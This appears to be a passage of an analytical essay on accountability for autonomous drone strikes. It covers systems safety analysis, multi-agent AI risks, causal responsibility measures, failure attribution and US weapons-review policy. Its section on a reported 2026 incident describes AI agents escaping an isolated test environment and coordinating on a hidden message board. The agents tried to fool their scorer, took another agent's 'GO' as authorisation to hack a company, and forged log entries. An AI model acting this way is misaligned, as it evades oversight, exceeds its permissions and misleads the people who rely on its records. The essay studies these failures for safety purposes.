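| Commander orders the search | Enemy supplies get through | Farmers are using the road | The light is still poor | The drones keep searching after the column has passed |
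| Operator orders a stop | The drones destroy a civilian truck | A military truck escapes | The drones are already diving | He lets them continue before he has identified the truck |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, they ask why a sensible person or a working machine would do each of these things. Suppose the update arrives too late for a trial flight, and the unit installs it because standing instructions require it. The ministry wrote those instructions for security fixes, where any delay helps the enemy, and nobody thought about updates that change what the drones recognise. The firm released the update as soon as its own tests were finished. The unit and the firm both did what they were supposed to do, but the drones went into combat with untried software.

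A search for a guilty person would probably end there, because no one broke a rule. Continuing the hazard analysis reveals that a command is missing from the drawing, because nobody has the authority to hold back an update. The commander couldn't have refused it even if he had worried about the dust. The ministry could let him keep the old version until the unit has flown the new one in local conditions, with an exception for urgent security fixes. This would be worth doing even if the old version would have hit the same truck, since the next update could have a different fault.

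STPA produces long lists of problems without probabilities, so somebody must still decide which to fix first. It also depends on who draws the control structure, and a team of engineers may easily leave out the farmer. Its main weakness is that explaining an accident is easier than predicting one, so a method's success with a famous accident is limited evidence that it would find the next one. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012), for example, uses the Black Hawk case to review several methods, including Leveson's accident model.

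### When an enemy chooses the conditions

Safety engineers mostly work against weather, wear and human error, but an enemy can cause failures on purpose. He might wait until the operator is tired, park military trucks among farm vehicles, copy the markings that the recogniser relies on, or lure the drones towards a civilian convoy. An error rate from ordinary tests then means little, because he will look for the conditions in which the drones do worst.

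STPA handles this better than methods that depend on failure rates, because analysts work out how an unsafe action could happen before considering how likely it is. William Young and Leveson have extended it to security, so the scenarios include deliberate attacks. Analysts can add "the enemy feeds all five drones a false picture" to their list, though they won't think of every trick.

Precautions against an enemy can also make accidents more likely, even when the enemy does nothing. By 1994 the Air Force had fitted its fighters with anti-jamming radios that Army helicopters lacked. The Black Hawk pilots flew behind hills to hide from air-defence radars, so their helicopters also faded from the AWACS screens. The airborne command officer was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap when he should have been stopping his own side's attack. These precautions contributed to Americans killing other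 Americans, although Iraq took no part in the incident. A military that hardens its drones against jamming and deception should therefore check whether it is making them harder for its own people to understand.

War also gives safety engineers less experience to learn from. An airline can fly the same aircraft on the same routes for years. Suppose the ministry wants to be 95% confident that its drones attack fewer than one civilian truck in a thousand. With no mistaken strikes at all, it needs $n$ encounters such that

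$$(1-0.001)^n \leq 0.05$$

which gives about 3,000. At four civilian trucks per mission, that means 750 missions in similar conditions. A software update that changes recognition restarts the count, or at least makes the old evidence much weaker. Trials on a range can supply some of the encounters, but an enemy who changes his camouflage makes those results outdated too.

Experience is also of little use if people can't share it. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and the Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had made the disciplinary decisions about the 1994 shootdown. By Bloomberg's account, the 2026 strike on the school in Minab fits Leveson's model closely, because the analyst's unconnected tool was a missing feedback channel and the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence misunderstood what the machine does. But outsiders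 can't test that explanation while the Pentagon withholds its report.

### Should people who report errors escape punishment?

The sailor who lost his tool felt able to report the loss because he expected thanks. American civil aviation encourages reporting more formally. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

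The US Air Force had two kinds of inquiry in 1994. Safety investigators promised witnesses confidentiality, because often only the people involved know what happened. Accident boards gathered evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and disclosed more to the public. On the day of the shootdown, the task force commander started a safety investigation, but the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident board the same day, and the safety investigation ended.

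The threat of prosecution probably affected what people said afterwards. Leveson and colleagues think there are many reasons to discount the pilots' explanations, because the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide. On the day of the accident, the lead pilot reported that the helicopters had first given a friendly reply to one of his electronic queries. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second, and blamed a fault in the system. He may have remembered it better the second time.

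The military investigated 14 officers, but only one, the senior director on the AWACS, stood trial, and a court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty. The lead pilot received immunity for his testimony at the wingman's hearing, though he could still have been charged on other evidence. Both pilots received reprimands and, the following year, a three-year ban from flying duties.

Still, an open inquiry doesn't prevent all learning. Within a day, commanders began to change the rules of engagement and put helicopter flight times into the daily orders. They later had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. The victims' families would have learned very little from a confidential report. After a disaster with 26 deaths, the obvious faults come out whoever investigates. Fear of punishment does more damage to the reporting of near misses, which outsiders may never hear about.

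A military can't promise immunity to everyone who reports an error, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches. It could protect reports of honest mistakes and near misses, and keep what people tell safety investigators out of disciplinary files. Prosecutors could still use the drones' logs, the video and witnesses they had questioned themselves. These protections would make some convictions harder, which victims might reasonably resent. But if an operator who stops the drones just before they hit a water truck expects a reprimand for launching them, the operator may not report the near miss, and the next crew may never learn of it.

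## What do multi-agent AI research and causal models add?

Accident researchers mostly study people who use machines. Multi-agent AI research is the study of AI programs, called agents, that act alongside and respond to one another, as the five drones do. Causal models, which come from a separate field, can quantify how much one contributor's choice mattered to an outcome. A ministry might use multi-agent research to foresee a group's mistakes, and an inquiry might use causal models to determine who contributed to a mistake.

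### How good parts make a bad group

Suppose the night-before update reached only three of the five drones, and the planner allowed a single attack. Under the old software, the lowest-numbered drone with a match attacks, while under the new software the drone nearest the target does. The firm tested each version on five drones, and exactly one drone attacked each time. In the mixed group, drone 1 runs the old version and attacks because it has the lowest number, while drone 4 runs the new one and attacks because it is nearest. Two drones therefore attack, exceeding the planner's limit, which never happened when all five ran the same version. If drone 1 had the new version and drone 4 the old one, each would leave the attack to the other, and a real military truck would escape.

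In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment with simulated cars. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, but the two specialised models failed in 31 of 40. The experiment was simple, the models are now old, and neither controlled a real car. But the failure doesn't depend much on which models were used, because each followed a sensible rule that was incompatible with the other's.

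Testing every mix is hardly possible. Five drones, each running one of two versions, make 32 combinations. The ten radio links between them can each be up or down, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ network states and 32,768 combinations in all. Many of these are near duplicates, but the firm's two tests covered very few of the rest.

### Which failures can happen under one command?

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. This is the most relevant kind for weapons under one command, since the commander gives every drone the same goal. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to reduce miscoordination, but see a continuing risk where agents must decide in a split second or where communication is impractical. Drones whose communications are jammed face this risk.

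Conflict, in their sense, happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Five drones from one unit should rarely conflict in this way. Drones from two units might, if each unit gets credit for the trucks it destroys and their drones rush for the same column. The reported rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots over northern Iraq was a human version of this problem. The risk is greater among allies who fight on the same battlefield under separate commands.

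Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at someone else's expense, as when firms agree to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposals for safe AI use one system to check another, so they fail if the two cooperate. A similar failure can occur without any communication when one drone checks another and both use the same faulty model, because the checker will approve the other's mistakes. This is better called shared error than collusion, because the two problems need different remedies. Cutting the link between the drones might stop collusion, but it wouldn't fix a fault they both have.

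The 2025 report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They matter to different degrees for drones under one command:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Five drones under one command |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Likely when jamming leaves one drone with an old picture |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | Likely, because of shared updates and spreading errors |
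| Selection pressures | Training or buyers reward unwanted behaviour | Possible if the ministry rewards hits more than restraint |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop | Possible if one drone's dive makes the others more confident |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises | Mostly a problem between allies or enemies |
| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Little evidence for drones with fixed rules |
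| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents | Likely if an enemy can send false matches |

### How much did each drone's vote matter?

After a strike, an investigator may want to know how much each drone's reading contributed. Checking whether the truck would have survived if that drone had voted differently does not always answer this. If three votes are enough and all five drones vote to strike, changing any one vote makes no difference, so by this test no vote caused the strike.

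Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting a vote as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some changes to other facts. They add restrictions to exclude potential causes that never took effect. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's throw isn't a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

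They then define a cause's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this choice would decide the outcome. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before one person's vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six scores 1.

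The same calculation works for the drones. If a strike needs three votes and exactly three of the five drones vote for it, each of those three scores 1. If all five vote for it, two must change their votes before another drone's vote becomes decisive, so each scores 1/3.

| Composition rule | Drones voting to strike | Score of each drone that voted to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five suffice | Three | 1 |
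| Three of five suffice | Four | 1/2 |
| Three of five suffice | Five | 1/3 |
| All five must agree | Five | 1 |
| Any one may act | Five | 1/5 |
| The leader decides | Five | 1 for the leader, 0 for the others |

The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount of responsibility.

The formula is most useful when the model includes the cause behind the votes. Suppose the update caused all five drones to misread the truck. Each drone's vote scores 1/3, but installing the update scores 1, because keeping the old version would have been enough to save the truck. An investigator who looked only at the votes would miss the update's role.

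### The same formula with people

Suppose the drones are replaced by four people, and the truck would have survived if the trainer had added pictures of trucks in dust, the legal reviewer had refused approval, the planner had chosen a later hour, or the operator had pressed stop. Each person's choice was decisive, so each scores 1. The problem of many hands tends to hide the fact that each person in a long chain can still be important.

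But the farmer also scores 1, because his truck would have survived if he had stayed at home. The formula doesn't account for the reviewer being supposed to prevent such strikes while the farmer was only watering his animals, so duty and role must come from outside the formula.

The score can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose two reviewers approved the weapon and either approval was enough. Each scores 1/2, because one reviewer's refusal would stop the purchase only if the other also refused. A ministry could lower both scores further by adding a third official who approves everything. It's hard to see why extra participants should make anyone less blameworthy, whether they are approving a weapon or pushing a car off a cliff together.

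The result also depends on which facts the investigator treats as variables, even when the events are the same. Suppose the link was jammed, so that pressing stop would have done nothing. If the investigator treats the jamming as a fixed background fact, the operator's failure to press stop scores 0. If the jamming is a variable that the investigator may change, one change makes the button work, and the failure scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice of variables may not be obvious, and the two sides in a lawsuit would choose differently.

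Their separate "degree of blame" takes account of what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility that the person could have expected before acting. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the commander thought there was a 20% chance that a farm truck would be on the road and a 1% chance that the drones would attack it if it was. If his order would be decisive in any such attack, his degree of blame is $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$. If he had read the firm's warning and raised the 1% to 10%, it would be 0.02. Not reading the warning therefore cuts his degree of blame to a tenth. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an investigator could use what he should have known instead of what he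 believed. This is sensible, but the investigator would then have to decide whether reading the warning was the commander's job.

The paper's definitions are not meant to measure moral blame, and they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. In its example, President Truman was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done.

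Gerstenberg and Lagnado later tested the formula on groups, using a game in which members counted triangles. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that the formula was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assigned responsibility to members. This result doesn't establish that people judge responsibility fairly.

Friedenberg and Halpern, whose 2019 work Hammond and colleagues cite, start with a group's blame for an outcome that its members could have avoided together. They then divide that blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much each member adds to the total over every order in which the group could form. If only the engineer and the planner together could have prevented the strike, by discussing dust and the time of the mission, each receives half the blame. This seems closer to what went wrong than asking what either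 could have done alone, though somebody must still decide whether it was reasonable to expect them to talk.

### Can software find the faulty step?

Engineers already face a version of this problem when they try to work out which of several language-model agents caused a shared task to fail. One agent might search the web, another write code, and a third combine the results. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures.

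They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is roughly the case where $k$ is 0. When there are several decisive errors, they count the earliest as the cause. This makes scoring easier, but it would leave the trainer as the only culprit in the farmer's case, because the missing pictures of trucks in dust came before the planner's choice of hour.

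Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors by reading the whole log at once, checking it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the error and 14.2% for identifying the step where it happened.

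Newer methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) adds a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the log. Its best combination found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Better language models alone don't seem to be enough. *ReCast* (October 2026) reported that three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step only about 11% to 32% of the time when they checked logs step by step. Those tests used Who&When and TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (April 2026). *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the right step than the right agent.

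Some of the remaining error may come from asking for one culprit. According to *DeFA* (2026), some failures in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several attributions instead of looking for a single correct one, and an inquiry into a strike should probably do the same.

Even the best of these figures is too low for discipline or a trial, since relying on a method that picks the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases would mean accusing many innocent people. The method could still give investigators a list of places to look. Drone failures would be harder to trace in some ways, because Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at a time and that a complete log survives, whereas drones act simultaneously and may destroy their own records when they hit a target. But drone readings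 are simpler than conversations, so engineers could replay a flight in a simulator and change one reading at a time.

### What 1,200 agents did together

Recent evidence of unplanned collective behaviour comes from a civilian case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

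*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, and the agents did not achieve their main goal during the period it studied.

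Agents also took on goals from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One agent noted that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. So copies of similar models behaved differently, and the refusals didn't stop the remaining agents.

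People also missed the early signs. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant the communication was. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests.

The incident also suggests that logs may be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries that agents had created, though all the ones it noticed were small tests. If agents can alter the record of what they did, an inquiry needs a separate record that they can't access.

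METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

### Language models in the command post

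Hardly any drone today could join such a message board, but the headquarters that sends it might use similar agents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models chose targets when they played nations over many turns in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average civilian harm that the models accepted, on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

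These results don't predict how a military system would behave, because Drinkall used publicly available models without military adaptation, and newer ones have since replaced them. The more lasting lesson is that a buyer who compared the models only on general knowledge and coding tests would have missed the nearly fourfold difference between LLaMA and Gemini. An earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, put AI agents in charge of eight nations and found some form of escalation with all five models it tested. Neither study included a commander who could reject the agents' proposals, so both are evidence about what such a commander might have to catch.

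The Pentagon is moving towards using such agents. In June 2026 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" to help commanders with targeting and other decisions, and said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. On the same day, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April but had not published the new version. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says future wars may require complete autonomy. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

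According to the doctrine, AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to verify it. As with the drones' confirmations, this adds little if the agents share a language model or an old database. Some targeting experts in the Bloomberg report suggest an automatic comparison with a public map, which would be more useful because the map can be right when the military database is wrong. Such a comparison might have flagged the school in Minab.

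Passing information between agents could also remove caveats that a commander needs. In another experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Current models would probably lose less information, and military summaries wouldn't use the humorous styles included in the experiment. But if the firm's warning about dust passed through several agents' summaries before reaching the commander, somebody would need to check that it was still there.

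### What carries over to armed drones?

Most armed drones run image recognition and fixed control rules, not language models. The problems with shared faults and mixed software versions still apply to these drones, because those problems arise from how the parts fit together. The causal formula also applies, since it works for any votes that an investigator can reconstruct.

The July incident applies less well here. A drone that can send only its position and the word "match" can't get another drone to adopt a new goal. A false match can still misdirect the group, but designers can list the possible messages and test them. That becomes much harder if drones can exchange instructions in ordinary language, or if language-model agents at headquarters assign the drones' tasks. Limiting the messages the machines can send one another is therefore a simple safeguard, although it also limits how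 well they can respond to surprises.

Public evidence on armed drone groups is thin on the most important questions. None of this research tested whether a group with mixed software and broken communication links stays within a planner's limits, whether investigators can find the faulty reading after several drones have exploded, or whether officers notice when a network of agents repeats one agent's mistake. A ministry could start with the first question at modest cost by flying unarmed drones with two software versions over a test range and cutting their links at random.

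## How do states check these weapons before and after use?

The main legal check between testing a group of drones and using it in war is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both say they review new weapons.

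### A review of the five drones

Article 36 prescribes no procedure. Going by a guide that the ICRC published in 2006, a review takes roughly these steps:

1. The reviewers describe the weapon, its intended targets and users, and the places where it will operate, and they collect the test results.
2. They check whether any rule bans this type of weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers.
3. They apply the general rules. They ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective.
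4. They ask whether the users could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions in the circumstances they are likely to face.
5. They approve the weapon, refuse it, or approve it on conditions.
6. They review it again if someone modifies it or wants to use it in a new way.

The five drones would pass the second step, because no treaty bans drones that recognise trucks. The third and fourth steps depend on test results, and the firm's warning about dust and poor light should have led the ministry to set a condition. The ministry approved the drones for use against military vehicles in open country. If it had added "not in dust, and not within an hour of sunrise", the planner would have had to choose a different time.

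This procedure works well for an artillery shell, which is a single object that stays the same after approval. The five drones are harder to review because they depend on other systems, their software changes, and their behaviour varies with the composition rule.

### What exactly is under review?

A lawyer could find one drone lawful without ever examining the system that combines the drone's readings with those of the other four. The target descriptions might come from a database and the search area from planning software, neither of which looks much like a weapon.

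CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to software that commands weapons. Any military program whose actions can lead to killing or destruction would then need review. This would close a gap, but it would go too far if it covered every program that contributes to a strike, such as one that forecasts the weather. A narrower test would be whether a fault in the program could change which object the weapon hits.

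Even the narrower test creates a lot of work. Suppose a ministry owns six types of drone, four recognition models and three command programs, which can be combined in 72 ways. A team that spent ten working days on each combination would need 720 working days, and most of the software would have changed by then. The reviewers would have to approve a few combinations and forbid the rest, which commanders would probably resent.

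### When does an update need a new review?

States broadly agree that a significant modification calls for a new review, but they have to decide what counts as significant. The error rate, the obvious measure, can be misleading in at least two ways.

Suppose the ministry orders a new review whenever an update raises the error rate by more than one percentage point. If five updates in a row each raise it by 0.8 points, the rate goes from 5% to 9% without triggering a review. The ministry can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version the lawyers examined, instead of with the version before it.

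An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose water trucks make up 2% of the civilian trucks in the test pictures, and the old software mistakes 5% of all civilian trucks for military ones. The update reduces the error to 3% for other trucks but mistakes every water truck. The new average is

$$0.98 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.0494$$

So the rate falls from 5% to 4.94%, and the update looks like a slight improvement, even though it is not an improvement for the farmer. Reviewers therefore need separate results for the kinds of vehicle that civilians drive on that road.

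### Should lawyers review the composition rule?

Burak Oktenli, who wants reviewers to locate the human judgement in each mode of a drone group, proposes in his Lieber Institute article that the Article 36 review should cover the composition rule itself. Suppose the five drones attack when three of them agree. The review might then produce a table like this one:

| Mode | What the drones do | Where a person exercises judgement |
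|---|---|---|
| All links work | Attack on three matches | Planning, launch, and the operator's chance to stop |
| The operator's link fails before any match | Attack on three matches | Planning and launch only |
| Two drones lose contact | Attack on three matches out of three, or on two, depending on a setting | Whoever chose the setting |
| Every drone is alone | Hold fire, or each attacks on its own match | Whoever chose the setting |

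Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so it arguably covers the number of votes, though a military lawyer could object that this is a tactic commanders should choose in the field. On the earlier figures, and assuming independent errors, the setting for isolated drones can raise the probability of a mistaken strike from 0.0012 to 0.23. Few changes to a drone's hardware would matter as much. Reviewers could leave commanders some freedom by approving a range of settings and forbidding the last one in the table.

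I think Oktenli's proposal is right, but he doesn't discuss one limitation. A reviewer who sees that all five drones must agree may forget that this gives little protection against a fault they share, so the review also needs results from tests of the whole group.

### The American directive

The Pentagon adds its own policy check to the legal review. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires that the people who order or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human within the decision cycle, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that he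 was wrong.

The military must show through testing that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask the operator. The military must test the weapon again after software changes to check that they haven't damaged its safety features.

**Senior review.** Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and officials of the same rank must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended surroundings can restart this process.

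Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are certain weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, and those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for the five drones. They need senior review if they search for trucks themselves, but not if the operator picks out a truck and they follow it. The same drones may be able to do both, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to describe them as only following trucks the operator has picked.

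Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought its revision seemed designed to ease these weapons into service. An expert told Breaking Defense, however, that the old version hadn't made clear whom to talk to or how to start a review, and that the revision supplied the mechanics. Making the process workable was sensible, because a review that nobody knows how to start can block good weapons as well as bad ones. But outsiders can't judge how strict the process is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

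### What changed in 2026

The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April describes a possible future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. In response to the NDTV report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that AI shapes but doesn't supply any. The Joint Staff said that the revision followed several years of exercises, wargames and study, and that it puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

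On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. No revised directive was public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum's reasons are that earlier administrations slowed the military down with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It includes some safeguards. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard testing methods. Its accountability section is mostly about free speech, surveillance and privacy. It makes commanders answer for obligations in those areas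 but adds nothing specific about mistaken strikes.

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff who worked on civilian harm.

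### Ten days for a legal review

The clearest change to legal reviews concerns weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September directs lawyers to finish reviewing such a weapon within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. The department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It adds that the rules on using these weapons stay the same.

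The Pentagon's reason is that drones keep appearing over American bases while requests for equipment are still pending. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. This is a serious reason, because a base commander who waits months for permission to use a jammer is also taking a risk, even if nobody has recorded it.

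Ten days may well be enough for a lawyer who has complete test results. The ten-day period begins only when the necessary information arrives, so it matters a great deal who decides whether that information is complete. If it does not include a group test in dust, the lawyer would struggle to arrange one in the time available.

The memo also puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, which mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also now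 requires components to send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The task force, which wants the weapons quickly, therefore handles the reviews that could delay them. The adviser may be independent, but the arrangement doesn't ensure it.

This policy wouldn't cover the five drones in the farmer's case, because they attack trucks. It could still become a model for other weapons if the Pentagon thinks it works.

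### A command for autonomous warfare

Around the end of June, Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, an office that reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. Its responsibilities include swarm software, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. In principle this should make reviews easier, because one office can require all suppliers to disclose their composition rules in the same form.

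On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to The Straits Times, he did so because war is changing faster than the military's procedures. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

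That last power matters because operational tests show whether a weapon works for ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions. A command whose purpose is to get drones into service quickly would be judging whether its own drones were ready. The project's leaders promised a strict standard in October, writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, MeriTalk reported. But unless somebody checks what the drones hit, combat performance is a poor measure of mistakes, and the farmer's burnt truck might count as a success.

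On 30 November, the leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project sent senior officials a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want to send the armed forces guidance by 4 December, confer with Congress about the new powers by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass a law, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo's account of the command's mission emphasises speed, scale and cost. It doesn't mention safeguards, but this proves little because a mission statement wouldn't normally cover them. However, the Pentagon hasn't publicly explained how the command will fit with the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

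### Who watches the weapon after approval?

Officials who approve a weapon are predicting how it will behave, and only monitoring can show whether they were right. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's nonbinding 2021 principles for responsible AI.

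Ten projects are a small sample, and "don't know" is a fair answer for those that were at an early stage. GAO also found a staffing shortage, which is harder to excuse. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about these principles was authorized to employ ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the others.

### Other countries

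Australia told the CCW's experts in 2019 that it controls weapons through a series of stages, from design and testing to an evaluation after use. Its civilian agencies must also name officials accountable for the agencies' use of AI, though that policy exempts the defence portfolio. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an accountable officer to the military chain of command. It proposes an architecture in which certain kinds of attack could go ahead only if enough designated officers allowed them.

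This is another composition rule, for officers instead of drones, and it has a similar weakness. To work at machine speed, software would give each officer's permission by applying instructions prepared beforehand. An officer's name could therefore appear beside an attack he never considered. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design and list its empirical validation among the open questions.

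**The United Kingdom** said in 2022 that it opposes AI weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. A 2024 Ministry of Defence policy requires its main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer oversees many projects and can ensure that updates are tested in dusty conditions, but is too removed from individual strikes to be accountable for them. Some lawyers want a named officer for each use of a weapon, which would be a different job, and a ministry could sensibly have both.

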